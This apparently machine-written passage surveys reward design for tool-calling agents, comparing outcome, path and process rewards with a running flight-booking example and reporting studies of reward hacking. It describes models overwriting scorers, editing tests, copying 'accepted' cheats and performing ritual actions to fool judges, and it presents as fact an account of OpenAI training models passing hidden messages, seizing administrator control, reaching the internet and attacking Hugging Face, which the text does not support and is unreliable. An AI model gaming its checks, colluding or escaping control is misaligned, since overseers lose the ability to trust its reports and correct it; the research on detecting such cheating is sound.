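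Kulkarni and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with different rewards and kept the other settings the same. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by the number of calls a question needs. All the rewards except ToolRL's include points for format and a correct answer.

| Training reward | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format and answer only | 94.4 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
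| ToolRL, with a reference path | 90.0 | 14.7 | 17.3 | 24.4 | 0 | 0 |
| TIER without execution | 95.2 | 14.7 | 20.0 | 22.2 | 0 | 0 |
| TIER without schema | 87.3 | 12.6 | 6.7 | 2.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Full TIER | 99.4 | 97.9 | 100 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| No training, three examples in the prompt | 85.3 | 72.1 | 59.6 | 69.6 | 57.5 | 50.3 |

The first row fits the argument about rare success. Without examples in its prompt, the untrained model got every question with two or more calls wrong, so the outcome reward had almost nothing to reinforce. Three worked examples raised its accuracy on six-call questions from zero to 50%, so the model was capable of more. On every question type with two or more calls, showing the untrained model those examples gave better results than training it with either the outcome reward or the ToolRL reward.

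### Did penalising valid alternatives cause the collapse?

Kulkarni and colleagues argue that ToolRL failed because longer tasks have more correct solutions, and its reward favours one of them, which pushes the model away from the others. They point to large swings in ToolRL's reward during training as a sign of this.

ToolRL's published formula can penalize a correct sequence of calls for differing from the reference. One example question asks for Japanese restaurants in San Diego with ratings above 4.2, and the agent can filter by cuisine or by rating first. The formula doesn't score the order of calls within one answer, but changing the order also changes which earlier reply each filter uses. Two of the five argument values then differ from the reference, and the reward falls from 4 to 2.67. A sequence in the reference order with a wrong rating threshold would earn 3.33, more than the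 correct alternative.

But a reward can clearly produce this collapse without penalising alternatives, which casts doubt on that penalty as the main cause. The variant of TIER without the execution points has no reference path, so it gives every valid route to the right answer the same reward. Its accuracy was still almost the same as ToolRL's at every number of calls from two to six. At four calls, the percentages suggest a set of 45 questions, in which case the two models differed by one question.

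The accuracy of only 14.7% on two-call questions supports the same conclusion. If the second call needs the first one's reply, the calls can come in only one order. The agent may still have a choice of tools, but with so few alternatives, penalising them is unlikely to explain such low accuracy.

A lack of execution feedback is a more plausible cause, since both ToolRL and the variant without execution points lack it. It can't be the only cause, though, because the variant with execution points but no schema points also collapsed. In that variant's training runs, Kulkarni and colleagues found that the model sent most questions to a few "safe" tools that always ran, whether or not they gave the right answer. They could isolate the effect of the reference path by keeping the full TIER reward and adding a penalty for departing from the path. If accuracy on long tasks stayed near 90%, the penalty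 would not be the cause.

The setup of Kulkarni and colleagues' comparison may also have hurt ToolRL. The model they trained with it scored 0.4% on the leaderboard's multi-turn conversations, down from 33.4% before training. When no tool could help, the model avoided calling one only 0.8% of the time, down from 79.1%. Both measures improved for the 7B model in Qian and colleagues' original experiments, so matching references does not always cause such a collapse. Qian and colleagues used a different base model and different data, and they trained on single steps instead of complete sequences.

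TIER's advantage is still large and is not limited to its own benchmark. On NestFUL, another test of connected tool calls, TIER scored 68.4% and ToolRL scored 47.6%. NestFUL counts a sequence as correct only if it matches the reference exactly, so the model trained without reference paths was better even at reproducing them.

TIER needs tools that an agent can safely try thousands of times, as Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge. An airline could let the agent train on a simulator but not on its live booking system. If the booking software ran the calls without requiring an identity check, TIER would give Run C full marks, because all of the run's calls would be valid and the final booking would be right. A developer who wants the agent to verify customers would have to make the software block unverified changes or add a separate reward for verification.

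### Rewarding recall alone

Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, trained models to answer chemistry questions with tools that look up compounds and calculate their properties. The reference solutions average 3.15 calls. One reward was recall, which counted only calls with the right arguments. Another was F1, which also falls with every unnecessary call. In both experiments, they trained Qwen-2.5-7B for 100 steps.

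| Measure | Recall reward | F1 reward |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per question | 18.33 | 3.06 |
| Calls that repeat a tool already used | 49.6% | 1.1% |
| Recall of reference tools | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Precision | 19.7% | 94.3% |
| Runs that used up the budget without answering | 97.0% | 0% |

The agent trained on recall found nearly all the right tools by calling almost everything. Unlike the bonus in the flight example, recall counts each reference call only once, so repeated calls didn't raise the reward. But neither repeated calls nor failing to answer lowered it. The F1 reward isn't based on the final answer either, but it gives the agent an incentive to stop calling tools.

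*ASTRA* (Tian, Wang et al., 2026) found a similar pattern with a reward that counts solved subtasks. If an agent solves *m* of *n* subtasks in *c* calls, recall is *m*/*n* and precision is about *m*/*c*. Training on recall alone made runs longer and longer. Training on precision alone made them very short, because an agent that solves one of four subtasks in one call has perfect precision. Both kinds of training eventually collapsed. F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, gives the one-call agent only 0.4, while an agent that solves all four subtasks in five calls gets 0.89. Training on F1 remained stable and raised the 32B model's accuracy on multi-turn conversations from 52.1% to 64.3%.

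But a higher F1 does not guarantee more correct answers. Dariani and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate the reference solutions, then trained it further with the F1 reward. In the second stage, its F1 for choosing tools rose from 94.8% to 95.9%, but the share of correct final answers fell from 69.5% to 64.0%. Both measures rose for the two Qwen models. Dariani and colleagues point out that their reward does not depend on how the agent reports its results, whereas the examples it imitated ended in complete answers.

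### Good steps and unfinished work

A model judge can reward steps without a reference path, but an agent can learn to exploit the judge, as one did with Gaia2's verifier. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) tested such a reward on agents that edit film trailers. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 716 tasks and tested it on 81 from films it had not seen. The tasks ranged from choosing shots to "Fine Cut", the longest, in which the agent adds sound and transitions to a rough edit.

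One model graded every turn, while the outcome grade came from fixed rules, a different model or both. The advantage of turn *t* was

*A*ₜ = *A*(outcome) + *λ* × *A*ₜ(process),

where the second term compares the turn's grade with grades for the same turn number in other attempts. One training run kept *λ*, the weight of the process reward, at 0.5 throughout. Another started at 0.5 and reduced it to zero between updates 20 and 30 of 50.

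| Training reward | Overall score | Fine Cut score | Tool calls per run | Runs cut off by a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 61.4 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
| Outcome plus fixed process reward | 0.334 | 0.239 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
| Outcome plus decaying process reward | 0.447 | 0.293 | 99.5 | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, the agent looked at more frames and wrote longer reasoning, which are sensible habits for an editor. But it often kept gathering evidence until it reached a limit, without delivering an edit. Late in training, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. On the task of choosing shots, the agent's score dropped to 0.482, below the untrained model's 0.657 and about what it would have got by selecting every shot (0.478).

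The process reward helped most on Fine Cut, where even the fixed weight beat training on outcomes alone. A possible reason is that Fine Cut runs mix good and bad turns more than runs on the other three tasks. In the untrained model's Fine Cut runs, the judge rated 17% of turns as good and 36% as bad, while on the other tasks it rated at most 12% as bad. An outcome reward gives every turn in a run the same credit, so training on outcomes alone takes longer to separate good turns from bad ones. The evidence for this explanation is only a correlation across four tasks, and the ratings came from the same model that supplied the process reward.

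Reducing the weight to zero limits the damage by leaving only the outcome reward in the last 20 updates, after the process reward has encouraged the agent to inspect its material. The bonus still doesn't meet the shaping theorem's conditions. Zhao and colleagues chose when to reduce the weight after seeing the fixed-weight run go wrong, so developers with other tasks would have to find their own schedule. The team ran each test task four times, which makes the scores more precise but doesn't show how much the results of a second training run would differ.

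### Ritual actions

A step reward can also lead an agent to perform actions that only look like work. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents with rewards for completing stages of a plan, such as reproducing a bug or checking a fix. Software verified some conditions for each stage, and a model judge decided the rest. One condition required the agent to try a fix, test it and try again. An agent could get the judge to mark this condition as met by running the same test command several times without changing the code.

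Wang and colleagues call such behaviour "ritualistic". To discourage it, they wrote rules that penalise a step if the agent

- runs the same command for the third time in a row
- runs a command that does nothing, such as a pause
- prints fixed text to the screen
- runs a script that only prints fixed text
- takes a turn without any action before the end of the run
- repeats a command within a stage without having changed anything.

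The rules only deduct points. Wang and colleagues avoided positive rewards here because agents could have learned to exploit those as well.

They then trained a 9B model for 30 steps with and without the penalties. With them, it solved 56.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Without them, it solved 49.4% and made 18.7% more tool calls, and repeated commands became 66.8% more common than in the untrained model. The model trained without penalties filled its runs with printed messages, placeholder commands and repeated reads. It still solved more tasks than the untrained model, which solved 44.0%, so its success rate alone would not have revealed that it was learning to exploit its reward as it became more capable.

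With the penalties, Wang and colleagues saw almost none of the behaviours on their list. This shows that the rules worked against known tricks, but the count would not include any new way an agent found to mislead the judge. The rules can also penalise reasonable actions, such as rerunning a test that sometimes fails at random.

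## Training on outcomes and on mixed rewards

An outcome reward doesn't encourage ritual actions, because it doesn't reward individual steps. The agent can take any route, and training strengthens whatever the check accepts, including better methods than the developer had thought of and tricks that fool the check.

Suppose eight attempts at the flight task include two like Run A, one like Run B, one like Run C and four like Run D. If the right booking earns 1 and anything else earns 0, GRPO gives each of the four successes an advantage of 1 and each failure −1. Run B's extra fare lookup becomes more likely, but so does skipping the identity check, because the only run that skipped it succeeded. The seven runs that made the check include four failures, so their advantages add up to −1 and training makes the check slightly less likely. Over many groups, these chance effects cancel out. But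 the reward doesn't favour the check, and if it sometimes uses up steps the agent needs later, training will tend to remove it.

Faulty checkers make exploits more attractive. If a coding task's tests reject every correct fix, only an exploit can earn the reward.

### Measurements from 2025

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes tests of OpenAI's o3 on software and AI research tasks. In some runs, o3 found the answer that the scoring program had already calculated and returned it as its own. In others, it changed how the program compared answers or replaced the program with one that always gave full marks.

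METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually reward-hacked in every run. METR suggests the difference arose because o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, though those tasks may also have been harder.

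These are probably underestimates. METR flagged suspicious runs either by their unusually high scores or by having a model read the transcripts, then checked the flagged runs by hand. When it used both methods on the same runs of an older model, it found five cases in total, of which the scores revealed only three and the transcript-reading model only four.

METR also tested added instructions on one task, running it 20 times with each instruction. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results.

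| Added instruction | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because medical researchers will use the result | 70% |

With 20 runs per instruction, these differences could easily be chance. o3 is unlikely to have cheated because it misunderstood what the user wanted. When METR asked it ten times whether one such plan matched the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. METR notes that its tests give the model no reward, so they show habits that the model probably acquired in training.

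*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured cheating without requiring anyone to judge what counts as cheating. It took tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, and used a model to change the tests so that they contradicted the written specification. An honest solution can't pass these tests, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheat. The agents could read and edit the tests, but were told to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests were wrong.

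GPT-5 cheated on 76% of SWE-bench tasks with one wrong expected value and on 54% of those with two contradictory tests. On LiveCodeBench tasks with one wrong expected value, it cheated on only 2.9%. Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, such as recognising a test's input and returning the expected answer.

Prompt wording mattered much more here than in METR's test. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest. On SWE-bench, a looser prompt raised its cheating rate only from 54% to 66%. Giving agents a way to flag a faulty task and end the run lowered GPT-5's rate on SWE-bench from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost nothing, but the agents also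 solved fewer of the original tasks.

Cheating in training can affect behaviour elsewhere. According to Rogero, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model that learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive, to disrupt monitoring and to sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

Telling the model during training that the exploit was allowed, a method called inoculation prompting, worked better. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), a blog post, quotes the researchers' hypothesis that the model learned from its original training text to associate cheating with other misconduct, so rewarding the cheating encourages the rest. One line in the prompt permitting the exploit would break that association. The post objects that a fix that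 depends on a prompt doesn't solve the problem. The method does leave the exploit in place, and Anthropic recommends it only alongside other defences. Later work found gaps in it.

### Reward hacking in 2026

Newer models cheat in more elaborate ways. Rogero cites a METR report that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one benchmark. In June 2026, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had a model review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. The reviewing model judged that in 63% of the successful runs, Opus had retrieved a known fix instead of working one out. The same month, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on its software tasks than any public model it had tested in that set-up. METR declined to treat the results as a robust measure of the model's ability.

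The most serious case happened during training at OpenAI. For over two months, models exploited an internal software system, at first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. It fixed the vulnerabilities and continued training, but within days the models found another way to communicate. They then reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to find the answers to their tests.

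Rogero also describes more direct evidence that training produces this preference. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research taught o3 that its users wanted one thing and the grader rewarded another. The model mostly chose what the grader rewarded, and this tendency was stronger at later stages of training.

These cases don't show how often models cheat in general, because researchers report the benchmarks where they find cheating, and those tend to be difficult or easy to exploit. In one collection of real coding conversations, nearly 2% of the conversations contained severe misconduct, such as false claims of success. Studies differ on whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor found that they generally do, except among GPT models. ImpossibleBench found the same, except among Claude models. On another benchmark, more capable models cheated less.

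### When one agent's cheat is accepted

Cheating can also spread without any training if agents see which of the other agents' work an outcome check accepted. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session in each round as one agent. About four fifths of the agents used GPT-5.6 Luna.

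The agents worked on ImpossibleBench puzzles, each with one wrong test. Their instructions forbade special treatment of test inputs and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. In the team experiments, they could open a shared record of the code teammates had submitted in the previous round. The record labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise, so it labelled cheats as accepted and correct solutions as rejected.

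Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some of that gap could arise because a puzzle that tempts one agent to cheat also tempts its teammates. Experiments with planted records avoid this problem. Adding a single accepted cheat to a record that had none raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1.

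Vaid also found that telling single agents that code is accepted when it passes the visible tests raised cheating from 4 in 68 to 30 in 68, even with no example to copy. This probably explains Luna's high starting rate.

A model that reviewed the code rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the rejected code still cheated. Adding a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid thinks the acceptance label works as permission, but the code also shows agents a method that passes, which would explain why they copied rejected work too.

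Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this effect and reported the faulty test in all 84 sessions in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, because another study found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

Of the agents that had learned to cheat from the record, 70% cheated again on a new puzzle in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap almost disappeared (39% and 32%). In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second puzzle given to these networks, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

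Real incidents are harder to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that picked up exploits from a message board, but notes that they probably would not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. In training, penalising visible signs of cheating can teach a model to hide them, so METR suggests using detected cheats to fix the scoring function. Run C doesn't exploit a bug in the outcome check, so neither measure would make the flight agent check a customer's identity. For that, the reward has to depend partly on the process.

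### Weighted sums and gates

The simplest way to mix two scores is a weighted sum, such as half the outcome score plus half the path score. A gate instead sets the reward to zero unless the run meets a condition. The table applies both to the flight example. The path score is the length of the longest common subsequence (LCS) divided by the number of reference calls, and calls match only if their arguments agree.

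| Reward | Run A | Run B | Run C | Run D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half outcome, half LCS share | 1 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.375 |
| Outcome, with a gate on identity verification | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted sum, with the same gate | 1 | 0.875 | 0 | 0.375 |

Changing the weights can't separate Runs B and C, because they tie on both scores. A better path score could rank Run C lower, but with equal weights the right booking would still earn it at least half marks. With a weighted sum, an agent can make up for a fault on one score by doing well on the other, which is reasonable for a wasted lookup but not for a skipped security check.

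Giving the path score a small weight does not necessarily make its effect on training small. Suppose four attempts match Run A and four match Run B. Under the weighted sum, their rewards are 1 and 0.875. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, each Run A gets an advantage of 1 and each Run B gets −1. Cutting the path score's weight from 50% to 1% would shrink the difference in rewards but leave these advantages the same. When every attempt succeeds, training can therefore discourage a harmless change of order as strongly as it would discourage failure in a group where half the attempts fail.

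Gates can make rewards rare. If an agent gets the booking right half the time and independently verifies the customer a tenth of the time, it earns a gated reward on only 5% of attempts. About two thirds of groups of eight attempts would then contain no success, and the agent would learn nothing from them. Any error in a gate's condition also removes the whole reward, so gates suit rules that software can check reliably.

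### EnvFactory

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvFactory*, trained agents on a weighted sum. Their software builds simulated tools and databases, and they used 85 of these environments with 842 tools. The reward is

*R* = *α* × *R*(path) + (1 − *α*) × *R*(state) − *γ* × *P*(length),

where *R*(path) measures how well the agent's calls match the reference sequence, *R*(state) compares the final databases, and *P*(length) penalises long runs. The weights *α* and *γ* are set by the developer.

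Xu and colleagues argue that neither comparison is enough to show whether a run is correct. They remove redundant calls from the reference and mark arguments whose values don't matter, such as the maximum number of results. This should reduce false rejections before the weights are applied.

They tried values of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1 for *α* on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. Equal weights (*α* = 0.5) did best, with a peak accuracy of 41.4%, and using only the path or only the final state did worse. This is evidence that the two scores contain different useful information, but one benchmark is weak evidence for 0.5 as a general setting.

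The full training, which began with imitation of example runs, raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the leaderboard's multi-turn conversations from 41.3% to 49.0%. Its average on τ²-bench rose only from 32.3% to 33.7%. Its score improved on the airline tasks but fell from 21.9% to 13.2% on the telecom tasks.

### Extra reward for successful runs

Gong, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Guided by Trajectories*, use the right answer as a gate on the process reward. Their method, AutoTraj, trains a 7-billion-parameter model to answer mathematical and factual questions with a search engine and a program that runs code. The reward has three cases:

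- −1 if the output has the wrong format
- 0 if the format is right but the answer scores zero
- the answer score plus *α* times the run's quality score if the answer scores above zero.

The last condition is meant to keep training from reinforcing well-presented steps that lead to a wrong answer. Run D would get no bonus, however good its other steps were. Runs A, B and C would all be eligible for one, so Run C would lose at most the bonus for skipping the identity check.

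Gong and colleagues had a language model repair poor runs, then trained another model to prefer each repaired run to the original. A repair counted as successful only if it reached the right answer and had a high enough quality score. That score comes from a formula that rewards short, unrepetitive and confident text, not from a reference path. The formula lowers the score for words such as "perhaps" and "recheck", so training on it may lead the model to hide its doubts or check its work less.

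AutoTraj averaged 34.4% over nine benchmarks, compared with 32.0% for the best competing method, and its runs were about a quarter as long. How much the process reward contributed is unclear. Without it, the average on four of the benchmarks fell from 34.95% to 28.97%. But five of the roughly six points lost come from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, where the number of correct answers fell from seven to one. The results without the process reward are also identical to those of the paper's basic two-stage method, which lacks the repaired runs as well, so the drop may reflect both changes.

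Better evidence for limiting process rewards to successes comes from mathematics. In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a model score solutions as fatally flawed (0), largely correct (0.5) or fully correct (1). When they trained on these scores alone, the answers grew longer and longer. Accuracy on a set of olympiad problems rose to 44.0% but later fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 training steps, while the judge's scores reached their maximum.

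Multiplying the judge's score by the outcome prevented the collapse but hardly improved accuracy (46.7%, compared with 46.3% for the outcome reward alone). Tan and colleagues then raised accuracy to 51.3% by adding an outcome advantage, which compares all the attempts in a group, to a process advantage, which compares only the correct ones. A likely reason for the improvement is that the process advantage still provides information when every attempt succeeds. Under the outcome reward, the share of attempts from which the model learned nothing rose from about 40% to 69% during training.

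For the flight agent, this method could heavily penalise Run C, provided the process score reflects the fault. Suppose six of eight attempts get the booking right, but one of those six skips the identity check and gets a process score of 0, while the other five get 1.

| Run | Outcome advantage | Process advantage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right booking, identity checked (5 runs) | 0.58 | 0.45 | 1.02 |
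| Right booking, no identity check (1 run) | 0.58 | −2.24 | −1.66 |
| Wrong date (2 runs) | −1.73 | 0 | −1.73 |

Training would discourage the skipped check almost as strongly as the wrong date. But if LCS share were the process score, Run B would get the same penalty as Run C.

### Extra reward for failed runs

The Agents-A1 team at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory made the opposite choice. In *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), a report on a 35-billion-parameter agent, the advantage for tool-calling tasks is

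*A* = *A*(outcome) + 0.5 × *A*(process) for failed runs, and *A* = *A*(outcome) for successful ones.

The process score is the share of rubric items that a run satisfies, and the process advantage compares failed runs only with one another. The team reasons that a successful run has already satisfied every item, so extra credit would count the same achievement twice. Failed runs differ in how close they came to succeeding, which an outcome reward doesn't measure. The report cites Tan and colleagues as a source for its own asymmetric design, although they gave process credit only to correct answers.

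The argument holds only if the outcome check covers everything on the rubric. The studies of corrupt success found that many runs pass an outcome check after breaking a rule. If the check covers only the booking, Run C counts as a success and the rubric never affects its reward.

Giving credit to failed attempts can also reinforce the mistakes that made them fail. Suppose one of eight attempts matches Run A, one matches Run D, and six stop after the identity check. Run D satisfies more of the rubric than the other failures. Its outcome advantage is −0.38, but half its process advantage adds 1.22, for a total of 0.84. Training then makes all of Run D more likely, including the wrong date. Tan and colleagues' rule prevents this, but the model then learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails.

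Whether to train on outcomes alone or on a mixed reward probably depends on how often the agent succeeds. The Agents-A1 team trained on only 64 hard tasks, using each one many times. They chose tasks that the model often came close to completing but didn't, so an outcome reward alone would have given it little to learn from. Tan and colleagues' models, by contrast, increasingly solved their training problems on every attempt.

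The Agents-A1 results can't settle the question because the report gives no result for training without the process reward. After imitation and reinforcement learning, the tool-calling model's average on τ²-bench rose from 32.5% to 82.5%, and its score on VitaBench, another test of customer-service agents, rose from 26.0% to 44.2%. These gains could come entirely from the imitation stage and the outcome reward. The 32.5% is also the team's own measurement of the starting model, whose official score is 81.2%. The team attributes the gap to differences in benchmark versions and test conditions.
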